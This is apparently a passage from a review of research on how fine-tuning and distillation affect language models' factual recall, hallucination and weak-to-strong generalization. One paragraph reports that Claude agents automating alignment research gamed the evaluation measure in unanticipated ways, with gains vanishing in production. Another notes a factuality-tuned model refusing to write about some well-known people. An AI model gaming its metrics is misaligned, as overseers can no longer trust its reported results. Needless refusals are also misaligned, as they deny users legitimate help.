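| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

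The researchers then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped then, leaving the unknown facts out of the training data made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model had learned everything in the training set, and the unknown facts had considerably reduced its test accuracy.

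A simple regression summarised the pattern:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. A model should score 44.2% after learning a set of only known facts and 28.6% after learning a set of only unknown facts. The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and epochs.

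Gekhman and colleagues also trained separate models on each category:

| Training facts | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, after 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, stopped early | HighlyKnown test questions, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
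| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

With only unknown facts in the training set, accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 epochs. The last column shows that after the model learned a set of unrelated true facts, it got nearly half the questions wrong that the base model had answered correctly every time. Accuracy was highest after training on facts the model partly knew, apparently because they taught it to recall other partly known facts. A developer who kept only the facts the model knew best would therefore lose some accuracy.

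Early stopping is a less simple solution than it looks, because developers usually decide when to stop based on measures other than factual recall. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human demonstrations for 16 epochs. The model began to overfit after one, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that further epochs improved human ratings.

The damage also spread to types of question that were not in the training data. On seven such types, the same regression gave +3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place was could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues thought this suggested that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers with no basis in its knowledge. But their main test can't show such a habit directly, because the model answered every question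 both before and after the damage, and the test measured only how many answers were right.

### What models do when they don't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at questions the model could not answer. Their hypothesis was that a model that can't learn the right answer to an unfamiliar training question can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the content of the question is a "blind guess":

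$$q^{*} = \arg\min_{q} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(q, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer in example $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss from using the same distribution of answers $q$ for every question. For supervised fine-tuning, the solution is the distribution of target answers in those examples. Kang and colleagues expected a model to fall back on this distribution on unfamiliar new questions.

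One test of this used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one training set of multiple-choice questions, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards choosing all four letters equally often, and the model trained on the second moved towards an even split between B and C. The familiar training examples had the same mix of letters in both sets, so the unfamiliar ones caused the difference.

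An experiment with trivia questions tests the argument about copying more directly. The researchers trained one model on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. They trained a second model to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question. As questions became less familiar, it abstained more often instead of guessing as the first model had. They trained a third model on just as many "I don't know" answers, but assigned them to questions at random. It abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

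The third model supports the prediction that copying can teach a student to withhold what it knows. A teacher says "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer, and if its gaps in knowledge were unrelated to the student's, the student would be in the same position as the third model. The gaps of real teachers and students probably overlap more, since both tend to know about famous people and forget obscure ones. In the earlier example, the teacher answered 35 of the 40 questions unfamiliar to the student and abstained on 5. If the blind-guess hypothesis is right, that student would guess about seven times as often as it abstained.

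Kang and colleagues also found some support for Schulman's remedy. They used reinforcement learning that gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. With no penalty for abstaining, guessing raised the expected score only if the model had a better than 60% chance of being right, and it increasingly abstained. On unfamiliar inputs, reward models, which predict the scores used in such training, also followed the pattern of the unfamiliar examples in their training data.

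Gekhman and colleagues tried "I don't know" labels on a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The percentages below are shares of all test questions, calculated from their reported response rates and accuracies.

| Answers to unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
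| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 7 right ones. That is an improvement for most uses, although it would lower the score on a test that counts only right answers. A developer copying a teacher can't relabel this way without first finding out what the student knows. Gekhman and colleagues ran the model 170 times per question to do this.

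### Interference between similar facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) returned to the damage to known facts and explained it differently, as a kind of forgetting. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other well-known facts. Accuracy rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy did not fall this way.

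Two methods prevented most of the damage. The simpler one was to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model still learned to answer questions, but it learned only 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. This method suits a developer who wants the model to learn the answer format but doesn't need it to learn the new facts.

The other remedy, self-distillation, let the model learn new facts as well. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts only and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on the full set with an added penalty:

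$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda\,D(p_{\text{frozen}},\,p_{\text{current}})$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. In the second, $D$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on old facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% without it. Penalizing changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well, leaving accuracy on old facts at 80% to 83%. The two larger models tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

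Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. The model might be learning to answer without knowing the answer, as Schulman and Gekhman had proposed. It might instead be running out of capacity to store facts, or new facts might be overwriting old ones that it represents in a similar way. They invented places, assigned each to a real country and taught these pairs to the model. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were the same for both kinds of name.

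The model learned all the invented facts, whether they used name-like places or random identifiers. After training on a million facts with name-like places, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale, including a million facts. If the model had learned a general habit of guessing or run out of capacity, its accuracy should have fallen equally in both cases.

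Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place's name with pieces of an identifier. The similarity column shows how closely the model's internal representations of each kind of name resembled those of real cities before fine-tuning.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
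| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their mathematical account treats the model's factual memory as a single matrix $M$. Each subject $i$, such as a city, has a vector $k_i$ called its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $v_y$. The matrix stores every fact by adding up the products of the two, and the model scores an answer by reading the matrix with the subject's key:

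$$M = \sum_i v_{c_i}\,k_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{score}(i, y) = v_y^{\top} M\,k_i$$

where $c_i$ is the stored answer for subject $i$. The answer with the highest score wins. One training step on a new subject $n$ with answer $a$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $o$ by

$$\Delta\,\text{score}(o, y) = \eta\,\big(v_y \cdot (v_a - \bar{v})\big)\,(k_n \cdot k_o)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls the step size, and $\bar{v}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. If "Bergadena" has a key close to Milan's, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score for Greece when someone asks about Milan. Teaching it the same about Loc_fcfb46ee hardly changes the scores for Milan, because its key overlaps less with Milan's.

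Over many new facts these small pushes accumulate. The chance of forgetting an old fact is approximately

$$\text{chance of forgetting} \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{S}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function, $m$ is the margin by which the right answer was ahead before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the key vectors, and $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new subjects. Facts with a small margin should be the first to go. In line with this, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell by 21 points, compared with 13 for HighlyKnown facts, when both falls are measured from before fine-tuning.

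The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but it fits less well when the number of facts also varies. If the similarities in the table measure overlap, a million random identifiers give an $S$ of at least 200,000 (a million times 0.45 squared), while ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, even with complete overlap. The identifiers should therefore cause far more forgetting, but they cause a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the name-like places. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all inputs and has no effect on the answers. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and the experiments support using it to describe which facts are at risk better than they support using it to calculate how many the model will forget.

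### Attention and shared wording

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, November 2025) had already linked the damage to attention, meaning how strongly the model draws on each token of the question. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught the model the facts about 2,000 of them in advance and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which one kind of fact, such as the university, was entirely unknown. Accuracy on that kind of fact for familiar people fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other kinds, and on real questions from Wikidata, fell by less.

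The model's attention to the person's name also fell. This would explain the errors, since a model that relies mainly on the words "What major did ... study?" can only pick a plausible subject. However, when Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values, errors on the real questions decreased while attention to the names fell further. Reduced attention to names is probably part of the mechanism, but it doesn't match the changes in errors closely enough to be the whole explanation.

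The share of unknown facts in the whole training set mattered less than whether the model also saw some known facts of the same kind. Even a small number of unknown facts did serious damage when they were the only examples of their kind. The order of the training data also mattered. When the last fifth of the data was known facts and the rest was unknown, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Mixing in the same known facts at random helped much less.

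Errors spread to new tasks mainly through shared wording. Training on unknown facts lowered scores by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording and by 6 to 7 points on tasks with different wording, and whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference. In the experiment with invented places, the questions had identical wording and only the names differed, yet using random identifiers as names did almost no damage. The two results are consistent if new facts mainly interfere with old facts that involve similar names, and similar wording makes the interference worse.

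### What the interference result refutes

Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Under that definition, their evidence against learned guessing is strong. The earlier PaLM 2-S result also looks much more like interference, because the model lost nearly half of the answers that it had given correctly every time, and a habit of guessing shouldn't cause that. The spread to other types of question doesn't require a general habit either, since interference could cross between types through similar names.

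But Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with questions the model had never been able to answer. A model can remember every fact it knew and still learn to make up answers to those questions. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test for this, because they scored only short answers to questions the model had known. Their result is evidence against guessing as the cause of forgetting, but not against the claim that copying a better-informed teacher discourages a model from declining to answer.

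The trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues is the best evidence for that claim, because changing only the answers to unfamiliar questions turned guesses into abstentions. It doesn't show that fine-tuning removed any caution, because all these recall experiments started from base models, which had little habit of abstaining to lose. A stronger test would start with a model that already abstains when it should, fine-tune it on a better-informed teacher's answers, and count how often it still abstains.

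### From databases to a teacher's text

Most of these experiments used short, true statements from a database, or invented facts in the same form. A teacher's text, by contrast, contains some false statements and often mixes known and unknown facts in one long answer. It may also state a fact only once, while the worst damage in the database experiments came after many passes over the same facts.

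Kaplan and colleagues came closest to real training on another model's outputs when they fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on 15,000 of the Alpaca examples, whose answers came from text-davinci-003. They measured recall with 229 questions about well-known facts, and had another model judge how often the student's responses were better than reference answers.

| | Preferred to the reference answer | Factual accuracy at the end | Change from the highest accuracy in any run (points) | Change from base model (points) |
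|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 | +3.1 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 | +4.3 |

Both remedies worked on a real teacher's text, and self-distillation did so without making the answers less popular. The 7.4-point loss is measured from a peak of 86.9%, which accuracy reached after three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, up from 82.1% for the base model. The final model answered about six fewer of the 229 questions correctly than the base model did. The timing of the loss is more worrying than its size, because accuracy fell to 80.3% in the fourth epoch, which was the best place to stop according to the judge's preferences. A developer who followed those preferences would have kept a model that had lost all of its factual gains.

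In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed facts the student did not know from ordinary long answers. They started with 3,468 Open Assistant conversations with human-written answers and had a stronger model split each answer into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked the student's base model five questions, with two attempts at each. They kept the claim if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradiction. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The stronger model then rewrote each answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

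They trained separate copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on the original and the rewritten answers, then asked each copy for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 varied subjects. The numbers of unsupported claims below are estimated from the percentages they reported.

| Task | Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
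| | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |
| Varied subjects | Original | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 |
| | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 |

Training on the rewritten answers removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims from the model's biographies, along with about half of the supported ones. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary version had made things up, although the new model also refused to write about some well-known people. This fits Schulman's argument better than it fits forgetting alone, since the model changed how it handled people it had little information about. But the rewritten data also included examples of refusals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing unknown claims from the effect of demonstrating refusals.

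Copying can also pass on a teacher's overconfidence. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly before distillation from teachers trained by reinforcement learning, but wrongly afterwards. On factual questions, the students usually failed by confidently making up an answer. They often still gave the right answer in at least one of 16 attempts, so they had not lost the fact completely, but it was no longer their most common answer. The paper attributes the made-up answers to the teachers, whose training had rewarded confident answers. Because the questions were selected for the students' failures, the results don't show how common these failures are.

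## Teachers that know less than the student, and students that teach themselves

If much of the damage from fine-tuning comes from facts that are new to the student, it should be safer to use a teacher with no knowledge the student lacks. A smaller, weaker model nearly meets this condition, and the student itself meets it exactly. These teachers can add little or no knowledge, but training on their outputs has improved students' reasoning and reduced their false statements.

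### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) couldn't directly test whether people can supervise models much more capable than themselves, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* they had small models supervise large ones. For each task, they split the data in half and fine-tuned a small model on the correct labels for the first half. They then fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels for the second half, including its mistakes. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do.

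Their main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Here the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. In one experiment the teacher was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which classified 56.6% of test images correctly. A newer network reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, it beat AlexNet by 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a score of 0.42.

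The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | What the student had to do | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Choose between two labels | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size |
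| ChatGPT's reward model | Predict which of two answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every case. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already has most of the ability it needs from pretraining, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Consistent with this, the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks when given five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Some of the test questions may also have appeared in some form in the pretraining data. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student saw no category labels during pretraining.

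The chess results are less encouraging. Some students fine-tuned to copy a much weaker teacher performed worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

### When a student copies its teacher's mistakes

The training loss is lowest when the student reproduces every label, right or wrong, but whether it can do so depends on how predictable the mistakes are. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and its mistakes are random. The student can't tell which labels are wrong, so it minimises its loss by giving the right answer a probability of 70% every time. If it then picks the more probable answer to each question, it scores 100%. If the teacher gets every question with a double negative wrong, the student can learn that pattern and will make the same mistakes.

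Burns and colleagues tested both extremes on a set of science questions. They first built teachers from part of the student's own internal representation, so that the student could reproduce all of the teachers' mistakes. The student barely improved on these teachers. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to make them as inaccurate as the teachers, it did far better than its labels.

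Real small models fell between these extremes. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which means they had copied some mistakes, although larger students copied fewer. Copying increased as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions theoretically. It finds that the student's results depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes those results worse. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), adding teacher-labelled examples can eventually remove the student's advantage, even when the student is much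 larger.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a confidence term, which rewards the student for keeping to its own answer. The loss becomes

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat{f}(x)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the label is "true", $f_w(x)$ is the teacher's, and $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the same loss as in matching a teacher's probabilities. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 for the largest students.

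Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 0.7 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.1. Ordinary training moves the student's estimate towards 0.7. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175, which is close to the student's own estimate. On the language tasks, this method raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest teacher.

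Smaller students did slightly worse with the term than without it. That makes sense, because the term reinforces the student's mistakes as much as its correct answers, so it helps only a student that is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher. The rounding also requires a rough estimate of how often each label should occur, so the method suits tasks with a few possible answers much better than free text.

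### What the recovered share leaves out

The share recovered compares the student with its teacher and ignores how good the student was before training, so it can make a harmful teacher look useful. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on reasoning traces from much smaller models that had already undergone reinforcement learning. The student solved 60.2% of the MATH test problems before this training. The researchers set the ceiling at 80.2%, the student's score after undergoing reinforcement learning itself.

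| Teacher's size and MATH score | Traces used | Student's score | Share of gap recovered | Change from student's own start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, 32.2% | All | 52.0% | 41% | −8.2 |
| | Right answers only | 69.2% | 77% | +9.0 |
| 1.5 billion, 59.0% | All | 71.2% | 58% | +11.0 |
| | Right answers only | 79.0% | 94% | +18.8 |

In the first row, the student "recovered" 41% of the gap even though it got 8 points worse. The last row is a real success, since a teacher slightly worse than the student brought it almost to the level of reinforcement learning. Picking out the traces with correct answers required an answer key, so the teacher wasn't the only source of information, but even the unselected traces from the larger teacher added 11 points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that how well a teacher lays out its reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy.

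*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a fairer measure that starts from the student's own score instead of the teacher's. On a test of social common sense, a student with 13 billion parameters scored 62.2% before fine-tuning, 67.0% after learning from a teacher that scored 38.5%, and 70.3% after learning from correct labels. By OpenAI's definition, the student recovered 90% of the gap between the teacher's score and 70.3%. Measured from its own starting score, it recovered 59%, which rose to 73% when it learned when to trust the teacher.

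Several other methods from 2026 try to pass on only what training changed in the weak model. *Allspark* (2026) describes one, Direct-OPD, in which the student writes the text and receives the reward

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{weak, after}}(y)}{p_{\text{weak, before}}(y)}$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the weak model's own reinforcement learning. The student therefore gets credit for text that this training made more likely. A weakness that the small model had both before and after should largely cancel out.

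Anthropic has automated the search for better methods. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days adapting published methods to a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. However, Anthropic reported that the agents gamed the measure in ways it had not anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production.

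Weak teachers can also help during pretraining. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), training students to match a smaller model's probabilities improved their scores on later tests, but made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data.

### More answers from a smaller model

A small teacher also costs less per answer. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, asked which teacher gives better training data for the same amount of computation. The cost of generating a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters $P$, so the number of solutions per problem $S$ that a fixed budget buys from each model follows

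$$S_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\; S_{\text{large}}$$

Generating one solution with Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes as much compute as generating three with the 9-billion-parameter version. If the larger model solves a certain kind of problem 50% of the time and the smaller 30% of the time, three attempts by the smaller have a 66% chance ($1 - 0.7^3$) of producing at least one right answer, compared with 50% for the larger model's single attempt.

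Bansal and colleagues discarded solutions with a wrong final answer and compared the rest. On MATH, at a low budget, the smaller model's data covered 11% more problems and had 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. At a high budget, the increases were 6% and 125%. But more of the smaller model's solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

They then trained three students on each dataset: an older Gemma model with 7 billion parameters and the two Gemma 2 models. When the datasets took equal compute to generate, all three students solved more MATH problems after training on the smaller model's solutions, with relative gains of 2% to 6%. Even the 27-billion-parameter model learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. The faulty reasoning apparently did little harm, since Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students' own reasoning to be flawed about equally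 often whichever teacher they had.

The result depends on the budget and on using an answer key to remove wrong solutions. When both models wrote the same number of solutions, the larger model's data trained better students. The larger Gemma model also had a slight advantage when the researchers kept every solution, since over 65% of the solutions from either model were wrong. With two stronger models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, data from Flash, the cheaper one, trained better students even without a key. But without that filtering, two of the three students learned more from five Flash solutions per problem than from 35, so more samples help only if not too many of them are wrong.

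### Ranking a model's own answers

These reasoning methods use an answer key to pick out the good answers. Facts in long answers are harder to check, because a single biography can contain dozens of claims. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues automated the checking in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and several answers to questions about 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split the responses into separate claims, which the researchers scored in two ways.

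One score was the share of claims that a fact-checking model found supported by Wikipedia. The other used no outside reference. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and LLaMA answered it 20 times. If 15 of the 20 answers agreed, the claim scored 75%. This measures the model's confidence in an answer, which is often a good guide to whether the answer is right.

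Tian and colleagues then paired up answers to the same prompt, marked the one with the higher score as better, and trained the model with direct preference optimisation. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, this method reduces

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far the model moves from it, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Supervised fine-tuning can only make the example answers more likely. Here training also pushes the model away from its worse answers.

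The table gives the average number of claims per answer for people and conditions that were not in the training data.

| LLaMA's training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unranked answers | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Preferences from Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Preferences from its own confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |

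Training on preferences derived from Wikipedia removed more than two-thirds of the wrong claims from biographies without reducing the number of correct ones. Because the test used the same kind of automatic check as the training, the researchers also hired people to check the answers, and they put accuracy at 58% before training and 85% after. Training on preferences derived from the model's own confidence produced biographies with nearly as high a share of correct claims, but they contained less information. On medical questions, this second method slightly increased the number of errors.

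### Why better answers can make a worse student

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried giving Llama 2 accurate text to copy. They gave the 7-billion-parameter base model retrieved documents, which made its biographies much more accurate, then trained the same model to write such biographies without the documents.

| Model | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
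| Base model | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Base model with documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on document-based biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| Trained to prefer its own more accurate biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| Trained to prefer document-based biographies to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the more accurate data made the student only slightly worse, but preference training made it much worse. In each pair, the preferred text was full of details the student didn't know, and the rejected text contained what the student would have written unaided. Because the student couldn't look anything up at test time, it could learn to produce that much detail only by inventing it.

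Human answers had a similar effect on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers that people had written to 3,200 instructions in Open Assistant, and its biographies averaged 21.1 correct and 26.8 wrong claims. For a second version, they used the base model's answers for instructions that called for facts and human answers for the rest. That version's biographies averaged 19.9 correct and 19.5 wrong claims, and GPT-4 judged the two versions about equally helpful. On a separate set of knowledge questions, though, the share of correct claims was about 54% for both.

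Later training for helpfulness increased errors again, because it rewarded long, detailed answers. After this stage, the version trained on human answers made 35.0 wrong claims per biography. The full FLAME method, which also used preferences for factual accuracy, reduced this to 28.5 and increased correct claims from 24.6 to 25.9.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that in preference training, the more factual of two answers is often the shorter one, so a model can satisfy the preferences by saying much less. Ordinary preference data also sometimes favours the less factual answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses this by adding a simple label for whether each answer is factual.

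### Training on what the model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates the question of who wrote the training text from the question of who decided which claims to keep, which FLAME does not do. The researchers used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters. The texts were biographies, plots of books and films, and definitions of medical terms, either taken from Wikipedia or written by the model itself.

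The researchers split each text into claims and filtered them in one of two ways. The external filter kept claims that the relevant Wikipedia article supported. The internal filter used a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether each claim was true, as a measure of what the model "believes". A language model then merged the surviving claims into a new text. If no claims survived, the researchers substituted a refusal. They also kept the number of claims equal across the main conditions, since shorter answers tend to be more accurate.

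| Mistral's training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Wikipedia, only claims the model believes | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Own writing, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Own writing, only claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Own writing, only claims the model believes | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

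The figures are the percentage of claims in new answers that Wikipedia supported. The last method did best for all three models on all three kinds of text, though for Llama 2 on plots it beat the external filter by only 0.1 points. Yet its training data was less accurate, since Wikipedia supported only 64% to 86% of the claims that the models believed, compared with all of those that passed the external filter.

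The gains in accuracy came with a large loss of information. Before the training, Mistral's biographies averaged 63 claims, about 19 of them correct. Afterwards they averaged 10.5, about 8 of them correct, and the model refused 29% of requests. Much of the improvement came from brevity and refusals, because even keeping claims at random raised accuracy from 30% to 53%.

Vagueness may explain part of the rest. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the internal filter accepted a claim that he published books, while only the external filter accepted a claim that named one of his major works. Each counts as one claim, but the first is much harder to get wrong. The internal filter's advantage of up to 8 points therefore doesn't prove that the model's output contained more true information. The comparison with unfiltered Wikipedia is more convincing, because the gap is larger and removing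 unfamiliar claims from Wikipedia text closed much of it.

### No new facts, and firmer mistakes

Tian and colleagues, FLAME and the Curious Case study all use training text that the model could have written itself. The mathematics shows what this can achieve. If a model samples its own answers and training favours some of them, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{old}}(y')\,w(y')}$$

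where $w(y)$ is the weight that selection gives to answer $y$. A filter uses 1 for answers it keeps and 0 for the rest. Preference training uses $w(y) = \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where $r(y)$ is the score the preferences imply. If every answer has the same weight, nothing changes, so any improvement in what the model knows to say has to come from the selection.

Suppose a model gives a scientist's birthplace as Turin half the time, Milan 30% of the time and Rome 20% of the time. If she was born in Milan, training the model on answers checked against Wikipedia can move it to the right answer. Training it on answers scored by confidence will favour Turin and make the model more certain of it. If she was born in Genoa, which the model never suggests, no weighting of its answers can produce the right one, and the best it can learn is to abstain.

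Selection can still improve answers to questions that were not in the training data, because it teaches the model which kinds of claim to make. Mistral's accuracy on plots rose from 14% to 60% after it trained on believed claims from its own biographies, which could hardly have taught it any plots. The internal filter also generally helped most with people and subjects that rarely appear in web text. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. Training on familiar claims removes the examples that teach the model to make up answers.

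The same method leaves a model's confident mistakes in place. Between 14% and 36% of the believed claims in the Curious Case data lacked support in Wikipedia. Some of these were true, but the model was also trained on the false ones as if they were correct. The total number of errors usually still falls, but those that remain may be harder to detect by asking the model again. Reinforcement learning can cause a similar problem when a model memorises its own errors. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation for a more modest purpose, to limit forgetting by keeping old answers stable while the model learned new facts from other sources.

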